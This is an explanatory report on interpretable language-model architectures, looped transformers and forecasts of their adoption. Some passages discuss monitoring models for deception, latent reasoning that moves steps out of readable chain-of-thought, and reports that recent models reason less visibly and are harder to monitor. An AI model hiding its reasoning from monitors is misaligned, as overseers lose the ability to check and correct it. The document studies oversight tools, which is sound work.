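Each labelled concept has its own learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of those vectors weighted by their activations. The unlabelled concepts produce û in the same way. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. The output matrix gives each possible next token a logit, which is its score before softmax. Because this step is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the residual. If the vector for "football" would add 4 to the logit of the token "goal" at an activation of 1, it contributes 3.6 at an activation of 0.9. Other labelled concepts might add 0.2, the unlabelled ones 2.0 and the residual 0.5, for a logit of 6.3.

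Steerling's labels come from software that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. A label records only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the model has to learn which tokens express it. Steerling also has about three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones. It uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

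Steerling is also a text diffusion model, and Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability. Measuring how much a word in the prompt mattered requires replacing it with a token that stands for missing text. A mask token works for this in a diffusion model, which is trained on masked text, but an ordinary model has no equivalent. The concept module doesn't need diffusion. Guide Labs also trained small left-to-right models with it, so a developer could treat it as a modification to an ordinary transformer.

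People can also control the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal states while it generates text. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly their vectors were added, because training had not included such additions. Guide Labs then included some of these additions in a later training stage. The average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and fluency rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

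### What the concept module costs

The module holds 4 percent of Steerling's parameters. Its size grows in proportion to the width of the vectors, while the rest of the network grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. Madsen and colleagues therefore expect it to hold less than 1 percent of a frontier model's parameters. The share is much larger in very small models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares concept-based networks with an ordinary network of 4.21 million parameters. A simple concept bottleneck had 17 percent more parameters, and a Steerling-style model had 44 percent more.

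The concept module's effect on quality is harder to judge. According to Guide Labs, Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the 57.8 averaged by six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, the gap widened to 26 percent on a different set of benchmarks, where Steerling averaged 33.6 and five of the same models averaged 45.4. Neither comparison isolates the concept module, because the models also differ in training data and method, and several of the others generate text from left to right, unlike Steerling.

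Guide Labs has cleaner evidence from small models that it trained with and without the module. It describes the effect as a small, fixed offset and not a growing penalty, but it measured a change in exponents. For left-to-right models, the loss fell with compute as C^(−0.060) without the module and C^(−0.070) with it. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the interpretable model improves faster and would eventually reach a lower loss. Guide Labs offers a more mundane explanation, which is probably correct. The concept module contained most of the parameters in its smallest models, so those models started out badly and had more to gain from growing.

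The fits are therefore weak evidence about how much the module raises loss at large scale, though nothing in them suggests that the effect grows. The best one predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. Closing that gap would take about 1.8 times as much compute, based on the exponent of −0.072 that Guide Labs fitted to this family of models. With an error that large, the prediction can't rule out a moderate increase in loss from the module. Training an 8-billion-parameter twin without the module would show the size of the effect, but Guide Labs compares Steerling only with other developers' models.

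### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling's concepts describe the last step of the computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make every step readable. In an ordinary network nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of places, and a single neuron often helps represent many unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. The OpenAI team removed most of the connections. After each training step, the code keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, and it keeps progressively fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

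To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removes as much of the network as it can while the rest still does the task well. Each removed part is fixed at its average value. What remains is called a circuit, and a smaller circuit is easier to understand. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code.

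The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another records which mark opened it. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of a circuit. But the team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

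*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights and finds that people can describe the function of a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of equal capability, both to train and to run. Most of the experiments used eight layers and texts of 256 tokens, and the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, which prevents efficient use of a GPU's matrix units. Current chips support a more regular pattern, with two zeros in every four weights, but it can at best double the speed. Gao's team thinks that better software would help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones and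 are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

The researchers see more promise in using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their internal states at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. This method wouldn't require frontier developers to change their architectures.

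### Readable neurons, words and experts

Softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, are a much smaller change. They replace the activation function in the feed-forward layer with x · softmax(x), which strengthens the most active neurons and suppresses the others. This discourages the network from spreading a concept across many neurons. In blind tests, the share of neurons whose role people could quickly guess rose from 35 to 60 percent. The network lost little quality, as long as a normalisation step followed the new function.

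Backpack language models, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues in 2023, are designed to be interpretable at the level of words. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense" vectors, which might separate the financial meaning of "bank" from the riverside one. The model's output is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text, and a transformer computes the weights. People can inspect a sense by seeing which next words it makes more likely, and editing it changes the model's behaviour wherever that sense appears. A Backpack needed 170 million parameters, 37 percent more, to match the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer.

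Mixture of experts seems promising for interpretability because only a few experts process each token, but an ordinary expert is too large to have one clear function. Monet, which Park and colleagues proposed in December 2024, therefore uses 262,144 tiny experts in each layer. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so the model builds each one by joining a half from one set of 512 to a half from another (512 × 512 = 262,144). The researchers trained versions with up to 4.1 billion parameters and could remove knowledge of a subject by switching off the experts associated with it. Gao and colleagues would like to combine experts with sparse weights, because using only part of the network for each token might reduce both superposition and computation.

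The table brings the language-model designs together.

| Design | Largest scale | How researchers measured interpretability | Cost against an ordinary model | Fit with GPUs | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units (2022) | Anthropic research models | People guessed what neurons do, in blind tests | Little loss of quality | Good | Research |
| Backpack (2023) | 170 million parameters | Meaning of each sense, and effect of editing it | 37% more parameters | Good | Research |
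| Monet (2024) | 4.1 billion parameters | Subject of each expert, and effect of removing it | Scores close to ordinary models | Fair, with many tiny experts | Research |
| Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Size of the circuit for each of 20 tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Poor | Research |
| Steerling-8B (2026) | 8 billion parameters | Share of each prediction that passes through concepts, and match between concepts and words | 4% of parameters; loss of quality uncertain | Good | Guide Labs' own releases |

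No frontier model is documented as using any of these designs. The closest to commercial use is Clarity, a platform that Guide Labs introduced in June 2026.

### A training bill

The main Steerling run took about 161,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and, going by its share of the tokens, about 6.8 × 10²² operations. A large model with 100 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 10²⁵ operations, or 148 times as many. At the same efficiency, that would take 24 million chip-hours and cost $48 million, assuming a round $2 per chip-hour.

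A concept module that adds 1 percent to the computation would cost about $0.5 million. Labelling the text would add about $0.1 million. Guide Labs labelled its text with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and a model that size needs about 2 × 10²² operations to process 17 trillion tokens. Drawing up the list of concepts costs extra. A good modification can save much more than these amounts. Attention Residuals, with its compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, would cut the cost of the same training computation by nearly $10 million.

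Any loss of quality would matter more than the module itself. If the developer needed 10 percent more compute to make up for it, the cost would rise by $4.8 million, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out several times that amount.

A weight-sparse model of equal capability would cost between $4.8 billion and $48 billion, assuming the reported ratio holds at a scale nobody has tried. The developer would then pay a similar multiple each time someone used the model.

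### Must interpretable models be worse?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's summary of one of her arguments, which is that if the explanations of a black box are always right, it isn't a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

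Rudin also denied that this choice usually reduces accuracy. In a well-known example, a short list of rules using only a person's age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. One reason to expect such cases is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that these sets are large in practice.

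The usual reply is that this evidence comes mainly from structured data, where each column of a table already means something. A rule can refer to "number of past offences" because somebody recorded it. A language model receives only tokens, so it has to learn something like "this sentence is sarcastic" before a rule could refer to it. Rudin's strongest claims about accuracy were about structured data with meaningful features, although she also described interpretable networks for images.

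Results on language models partly support Rudin. Concept layers and softmax linear units show that developers can make one layer, or one kind of neuron, more readable with only a modest loss in performance or efficiency. Weight-sparse transformers show that making the whole network readable causes a large loss, at least with current methods. Guide Labs found a smaller version of this trade-off when it removed the residual ε to force every prediction through the concepts. The model became so much worse that the team kept ε. An interpretable language model of equal quality may still exist among the many possible models, but nobody has yet found a way to train one at reasonable cost.

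Kayser-Bril argues that interpretable models are neglected for commercial reasons, because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head. This explains little about language models, since interpretable ones are as hard to build as any other. He also suggests that lawmakers could require an interpretable model wherever it performs as well as an opaque one. That proposal is more relevant to language models because it would give developers a reason to adopt a design that saves them nothing.

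### Computation that goes elsewhere

A model can have a readable part that has little effect on its output. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises this worry about Guide Labs' model. Training a model to display the right concepts might make it look interpretable even though those concepts don't affect its decisions.

The equations answer the objection for the final step, because every concept's vector is part of the sum that determines the output. But the module itself does little to make the model rely on the concepts. Substituting ε = h − k̂ − û into the sum gives h̄ = h, so outside training the output matrix receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module. Information can pass through the "bottleneck" in the residual. Training gives the concepts a real role by randomly dropping values from the residual (at a rate of 10 percent at first and later 30), so that the model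 learns to manage without them.

Guide Labs measures the result with a score called concept contribution, the share of the logit's total magnitude that comes from concepts. Its release post, *Steerling-8B*, reported a score of over 84 percent, and the later paper reports 88 percent after the second training stage. The score counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. In the "goal" example above, labelled concepts contributed 3.8, unlabelled ones 2.0 and the residual 0.5, so the score is 5.8/6.3, or 92 percent. The score would be the same if labelled concepts had contributed only 0.3 and unlabelled ones 5.5, even though just 5 percent of the prediction would then come from concepts people can name.

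A variable labelled as one concept can also encode other information, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Because an activation is a number rather than a yes or no, the network could use 0.71 for one gender and 0.74 for the other, and both would look like "sports". Someone who switched the concept off would see exactly the predicted effect on the output but still misunderstand why.

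To address leakage, Koh and colleagues trained the concept estimates separately from the rest of the model. Steerling uses a weaker version of this remedy. Early in training, the code replaces the model's estimates with the true labels, so the language-modelling loss can't push extra information into the estimates. It then phases out the true labels because the finished model won't have them, and leakage may return as a result.

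None of Guide Labs' four interpretability scores directly measures whether a concept's activation carries information beyond its label. The closest one measures overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, where lower is better, and it nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86. A more direct test would be to try to predict a person's gender from the "sports" activation alone.

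The older designs have similar gaps. In a Backpack, the senses are readable but the transformer that weights them isn't. Elhage and colleagues found signs that softmax linear units made some concepts clearer by hiding others, which the network shrank to very small values before the normalisation step amplified them again. If so, some neurons became easier to read while the rest of the layer became harder to understand.

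Weight-sparse circuits hold up better. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the model by fixing them at their average values. The model could still do the task when they removed everything except the circuit, but mostly couldn't when they removed only the circuit. This is a fairly gentle test, however, and they found that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, in which each removed part takes values from unrelated texts.

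This difference matters a lot for a developer who wants to monitor a model for deception. A concept layer shows which topics influenced the next word, but any planning would happen in the blocks before it, which are as opaque in Steerling as in other transformers.

### Looped transformers and hidden reasoning

Some recent designs make models harder to interpret. Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can check those steps for signs of trouble. The text may not reflect the real computation, but it is the most readable thing most models produce. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes latent reasoning, which moves the steps into the model's internal vectors so that the model no longer has to put every step into words.

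A looped transformer does this by running the same layers several times for each token:

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

F is a block of layers with fixed parameters, and h is the internal state that F updates on each pass. *LoopRPT* (2026) describes this as reasoning in several steps without writing intermediate tokens.

Looping, or running the same layers more than once, is attractive because it can get more out of each parameter. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence. One 125-million-parameter model for phones gained 0.7 points of average accuracy when it ran each layer twice. Its running time on an iPhone rose only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with twice as many separate layers took 29.0. In another comparison, two models trained on the same amount of text and ran 24 layers per token, but one used 12 distinct layers twice. The looped model scored higher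 on mathematics problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Looping therefore seems to suit reasoning better than recalling facts, which may depend more on the number of parameters.

Looping a model's layers doesn't save computation unless the model can stop early. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, has a core of four layers, and users can choose how many times the core runs.

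| Passes through the core | Accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5% | 726 |
| 16 | 64.7% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 201 |

Going from 16 passes to 32 nearly halved the speed and raised accuracy by half a point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes the gains from extra passes as unreliable. A model could in principle use more passes on hard tokens and fewer on easy ones, but only if the software supports it. Le and colleagues note that the released code for Ouro, another looped model, can pick an early answer but still runs all the remaining passes.

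How much looping hurts interpretability depends on what the model carries from one token to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a written token conveys at most about 17 bits, while an internal vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 65,536. In a looped transformer, the hidden passes end when the model outputs a token, so the hidden chain has a fixed maximum length, just as it does in an ordinary model with more layers. Huginn at 32 passes applies its core layers 128 times, which makes it deep but still subject to the same kind of limit. A model that feeds its internal state directly into the next token's computation has no such limit, so it could reason for thousands of steps without writing any of them down.

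Loops can make some aspects of a model easier to interpret. The same block runs on every pass, so its successive states are directly comparable, and researchers can often turn each state into a provisional prediction. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracks the states of eight models pass by pass, using the models' own outputs instead of extra probes. A training method called RELAY teaches each pass to predict the matching step of a written solution. However, it needs worked solutions for training, and a pass that can predict a written step might also be computing something else, which is the same leakage problem.

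Most public looped models have between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters. GLM-5.4 is the only documented looped model at the frontier, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reported to be another. As of early December 2026, no documented frontier model carries its full internal state from one token to the next in place of written reasoning.

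## Forecasting whether an interpretable design will be deployed

Existing forecasts about architecture cover whether anything will replace the transformer, but not whether people could interpret the replacement. They are still relevant to interpretable designs, because a fully interpretable network would probably have to replace the transformer. A single interpretable component wouldn't have to, so the adoption record of past transformer modifications is a better guide to whether it will be deployed.

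### The wager between Rush and Frankle

By October 2022, Harvard computer scientist Jonathan Frankle had bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Rush took the other side because he was interested in S4, the state space model that preceded Mamba, and because he wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

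Rush expected to lose his bet. In a podcast interview with Potts (2022), he said that training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. He also said that hardware makers build for the transformer because it works, and that the new hardware then makes alternatives harder to try. This feedback loop extends Hooker's hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware.

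The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". On the page for Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a trader who had asked Rush reported that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts raised diffusion, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

Hybrids are harder to classify. Raschka documents that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro use linear attention and the other 24 use a form of softmax attention. Rush could correctly argue that about three quarters of the layers do what recurrent networks used to do. Frankle could correctly reply that the layers still have queries, keys and values, and that the developers were unwilling to remove ordinary attention completely.

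The dispute will matter only if a hybrid leads most benchmarks. As of early December 2026, the strongest models are closed and their developers don't disclose which layers they use, so the two men may have to settle the bet by an educated guess. With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win.

### What the forecasting sites show

Manifold is a site where people trade predictions with play money, and Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without trading. Both have questions that resemble the wager, including a Metaculus question about language benchmarks that uses the same date and almost the same wording.

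Other questions separate transformers from new architectures differently. The loosest definition of a transformer is in Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which counts any model that is recognisably a modified transformer. A rival has to differ from the transformer as much as the transformer differed from recurrent networks. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires a model to move information between tokens mainly through attention, and it accepts linear attention but not state space layers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* would count a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other parts as new if it were clearly better in some important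 way and about as good at most tasks.

| Question | Site | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a transformer-like model lead on January 1, 2027? | Manifold | 64% | April 2026 |
| Will transformers lead most language benchmarks on that date? | Metaculus | 98% | By November 2026 |
| Will the best language model still be a recognisable transformer by 2026? | Manifold | 97% | December 2025 |
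| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | Manifold | 44% | February 2026 |
| Will a significantly different architecture reach the frontier by the end of 2026? | Manifold | 28% | May 2026 |

Confidence in the transformer has grown. The Manifold market on the wager was at 56 percent in August 2025, and the Metaculus question was at 72 percent in October 2024. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

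The questions in the first two rows are nearly the same, so most of the gap between 64 and 98 percent doesn't reflect different views of the technology. The dates differ, only 20 people had contributed to the Metaculus figure, and Manifold's play money gives traders little reason to correct a wrong price. Some Manifold traders may also have worried about how Rush and Frankle would treat hybrids.

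The definitions can conflict. Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a transformer in the AGI question because its main layer is a form of linear attention. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 probably doesn't count as one, because its main layer is Mamba-2. Yet both layers keep a fixed-size state for the same reason. Someone could also plausibly call K3.1 Pro a "significant fusion", which would make it a transformer in one market and a departure from the transformer in another. After the release of Mamba-3, an automated trader put the last question in the table at 75 percent, and another trader told it to recheck the criteria.

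### Lindy's Law

A different approach uses only the transformer's age. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it will need something better than language models. He argues that something better could arrive soon, using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

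The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the transformer's reign. Let f be the fraction of the reign that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Nine years have passed, so the whole reign is 9/f years. More than x years remain if 9/f is greater than 9 + x, which is the same as f being less than 9/(9 + x). Since all values of f are equally likely,

P(no successor for x more years) = 9/(9 + x)

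At x = 3 this is 0.75, so there is a 25 percent chance of a successor within three years. At x = 9 it is 0.5, so the median is nine years. The distribution has a long tail, with a 75th percentile of 27 years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25th percentile is about five years and the median is 16.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that we are observing the transformer at a random moment. Someone who knew only the transformer's age might accept that, but researchers also know of thirteen prominent attempts to replace it and of the money now invested in it. Alexander treats the estimate as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI itself will soon speed up the work. But he also argues that developers won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale, which is a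 reason to expect a longer wait.

In mid-2020, when the transformer was three years old, the formula gave an even chance of a successor by mid-2023. None came, but one miss at even odds is only weak evidence against the formula. Its estimate also agrees well with a thinly traded prediction market, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which stood at 15 percent in April 2026. The formula gives 16 percent for the 20 months then remaining.

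An interpretable design could also take years to reach a frontier model after it is invented. Linear attention took 55 months, and much of that time went into making the layer accurate and fast, which a bigger data centre doesn't do. Alexander is more optimistic and expects little delay, arguing that the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went mostly on scaling up, which developers have now done.

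The formula gives a 36 percent chance of a successor within the next five years. It does not estimate the chance that people could interpret that successor.

### Estimating a rate from thirteen cases

None of the thirteen attempts to replace the transformer has succeeded throughout a frontier model. The observed rate is zero, but a forecast of zero would mean that no replacement could ever succeed. Laplace's rule of succession is the standard correction. After s successes in n cases, it estimates the next case's chance of success as

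(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It then averages over those rates, giving more weight to the ones that make the observed cases more probable. With 0 successes in 13 cases, the estimated chance that the next case succeeds is 1/15, or about 7 percent.

Thirteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the table also gives an upper bound, which is the highest rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing so few successes.

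| Reference class | Successes | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements used throughout a frontier model | 0 of 13 | 7% | 21% |
| Replacements used at least as a component | 2 of 13 | 20% | 41% |
| Modifications that Narang and colleagues tested in 2021 | About 4 of 40 | 12% | 21% |
| Language-model designs built for interpretability | 0 of 5 | 14% | 45% |

The last row contains the right kind of design, but its 14 percent comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 50 percent, and five failures lower that only to 14 percent. A common alternative adds half a success and one case, instead of one success and two cases. It gives 8 percent for the last row and 4 percent for the first. This change of convention nearly halves the last row's estimate because five cases are too few to constrain it much.

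The third row is a better starting point for an interpretable component, because it has more cases and they were selected more fairly. Narang's test is also about five years old, so 12 percent can serve as a rough five-year rate. The first row is the natural starting point for a network that is readable throughout.

### Whether any adopted design was a net cost

The base rates come mostly from designs meant to make models cheaper or better. Has a developer ever adopted a design that made its model worse or more expensive, to gain some other benefit?

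Developers don't seem to have adopted any new architecture without a reason of cost, quality or stability. Of the thirty proposals in the dated list, 17 reached a frontier model in some form, and developers had such a reason for every one. Attention Residuals is the closest to an exception because it makes a model slightly more expensive to train and run, but its compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 far outweighs the added expense. Looping also uses extra computation per token, but developers expect it to improve reasoning.

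So none of the designs behind the base rate succeeded in the way an interpretable design would need to. This is a serious problem for the forecast, because using the 12 percent unadjusted would assume that developers are as willing to adopt a design that uses more resources as one that saves them.

Bayes' rule gives a way to correct for it. It works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

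new odds = old odds × (share of adopted designs that are a net cost) / (share of other designs that are a net cost)

By Laplace's rule, 0 of 17 becomes 1/19, or 5 percent, for the top of the fraction. The bottom can be roughly estimated from the Tencent test, where 6 of 19 modifications, or 32 percent, made the model worse. The fraction is then about one sixth. This estimate is crude, because other developers later made two of those six modifications work (hyper-connections and Attention Residuals), and being worse in one test is not quite the same as being a net cost. Still, it would take a large error to bring the fraction up to one.

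Developers hesitate to adopt even designs that promise to save money. *Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that there is no consensus on whether the benefits of hybrids and other new architectures justify the risk and effort of scaling them up. Developers will hesitate longer over an interpretable design if it doesn't save money.

### Adjusting the rate for two designs

The next table applies this correction and three others to the cheapest interpretable design, a concept module like the one in Steerling-8B, and to the most thorough, a weight-sparse transformer. Each multiplier applies to the odds.

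| | Concept module | Weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 12% | 7% |
| Cost, with no gain in capability | × 1/6 to 1/2 | × 1/100 to 1/10 |
| Scale shown so far | × 1 to 1.5 | × 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Fit with the hardware | × 1 to 1.5 | Already in the cost |
| Possible entry as a component | Already in the starting rate | Already in the starting rate |
| Resulting probability | 2% to 13% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

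The high estimate for the concept module starts from odds of 5/37, which correspond to a probability of 12 percent. Multiplying those odds by 1/2, 1.5 and 1.5 gives 0.15, or a probability of 13 percent. The multiplier for added computation and reduced quality could be as mild as 1/2 because the module adds only about 1 percent to a large model's computation, and its effect on quality might be too small to notice.

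Scale and hardware count slightly in the module's favour. It was tested at eight billion parameters, which is far short of a frontier model but larger than the scale at which most of the ideas in Narang's sample had been tested. The module also consists of ordinary matrix operations, whereas some of the ideas in that sample slowed training down.

Giving the module further credit for entering as a component would count the same advantage twice, because the 12 percent figure already describes modifications, all of which leave most of the transformer in place. A separate hardware penalty for the weight-sparse design would also be double-counting, because its estimated compute partly reflects how badly scattered weights fit GPUs.

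Apart from the one-sixth, these multipliers are judgements, and someone else could reasonably halve or double any of them. That might change the individual figures, but the contrast between the two columns would remain.

### Why more attempts help less than expected

An advocate of interpretable networks might answer that only one design has to succeed. If k designs each have a probability p of adoption, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

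1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 7 percent, near the middle of the range for a concept module, the chance that at least one design is deployed would be 25 percent with four designs and 52 percent with ten.

The designs aren't independent, though. They could all fail for the same reason, which is that no frontier developer is willing to give anything up for interpretability. Suppose the chance that at least one developer is willing is 25 percent. If each design is still to have a 7 percent chance overall, it must have a 28 percent chance in the case where someone is willing (0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07). The chance of at least one success is then

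0.25 × (1 − 0.72^k)

| Number of designs | Independent | All need a willing developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 25% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 24% |

Ten designs have only a slightly better chance than four, and even a thousand couldn't exceed 25 percent, the chance of a willing developer. That figure is invented for the example, but any condition shared by all the designs limits the total chance in the same way. Raising the chance of a willing developer to 50 percent would double every figure in the last column if each design's 28 percent stayed the same. Someone who wants an interpretable model at the frontier may therefore achieve more by changing what developers want than by inventing another design.

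### Safety measures that developers paid for

Developers sometimes accept drawbacks in exchange for safety, so the record of new architectures isn't the only relevant reference class. The best-documented case is a set of classifiers that Anthropic built to screen conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

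The later history suggests that a frontier developer will accept less than a quarter more compute for safety. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the overhead and the refusals made the first system less practical to deploy. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced the overhead. One improved classifier made the system more robust but needed 50 percent more compute. The team then put a probe in front of it that uses very little compute. The probe reads the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. The whole system now increases compute by about 1 percent.

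A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $237 million at about 24 percent and $10 million at 1 percent. It is well documented that companies will pay about 1 percent, but not that they will pay 24 percent for long.

A concept module would also add roughly one percent to a large model's computation, so the extra computation alone doesn't rule it out. The possible loss of quality is a harder obstacle. A classifier runs alongside the model and leaves most answers unchanged, while a concept module takes part in training and could make every answer slightly worse. A developer can also switch off or replace a classifier in an afternoon.

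Anthropic's policy also gave the company a reason to pay for stronger protections. The policy requires them when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is safely below those thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A similar rule requiring readable internals, in a company's policy or in law, would raise the chance that an interpretable design is deployed more than a modest improvement to the design would.

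OpenAI reportedly limited looping in GPT-6 Astra for the sake of legibility. Forgoing part of a gain is easier than accepting a loss, but the limit suggests that at least one frontier developer considers legibility when choosing an architecture.

This second class can't give a rate, because nobody has a list of the safety measures that developers rejected as too expensive. It does show that the chance of a developer being willing isn't close to zero.

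### Law, liability and customers

American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results. Neither rule requires a particular architecture, so a lender can comply by using an opaque model with a separate method for producing reasons. Most will choose that if it is cheaper.

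Kayser-Bril's proposed legal requirement would be a stronger incentive, but it would not affect frontier language models yet, because no readable model performs as well as an opaque one.

Liability could encourage or discourage companies from deploying an interpretable design. A company that can show which concepts drove a harmful answer can find the fault sooner and may be able to prove that it took reasonable care. But a record of those concepts could also prove that the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a customer's ethnic group, so lawyers may prefer that the company not create one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether courts come to treat deploying an unreadable model as negligent in itself.

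Customer demand for interpretability matters most outside the frontier. A hospital or an insurer may accept a weaker model whose reasoning can be inspected, particularly for a narrow task where it performs nearly as well. The general public chooses chatbots on capability and price, and there is little sign that many people would switch to one because its last layer is interpretable.

### Interpretability after training

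The low-compute probe in Anthropic's classifier system is an interpretability tool that works on an ordinary model. For a developer, the main alternative to a readable architecture, such as one with Steerling's concept module, is therefore a transformer with probes attached.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards such tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. That team's long-term aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

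An interpretable architecture takes too long for that schedule. A team that needs results in six months can train a probe on the current model, but it can't wait for a new design to go through small tests, large tests and a full training run.

Lindsey's reasons for the change also contain the best argument for readable designs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As text becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, developers have to examine the model's internals. If probes work well enough for this, they will remove most of the demand for a new architecture. A design with reliable internal labels will look much more attractive than it does now if probes fail in a public and damaging way. The present evidence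 favours probes, which already run on live traffic.

### Research that AI now does

Past rates come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and that is changing quickly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

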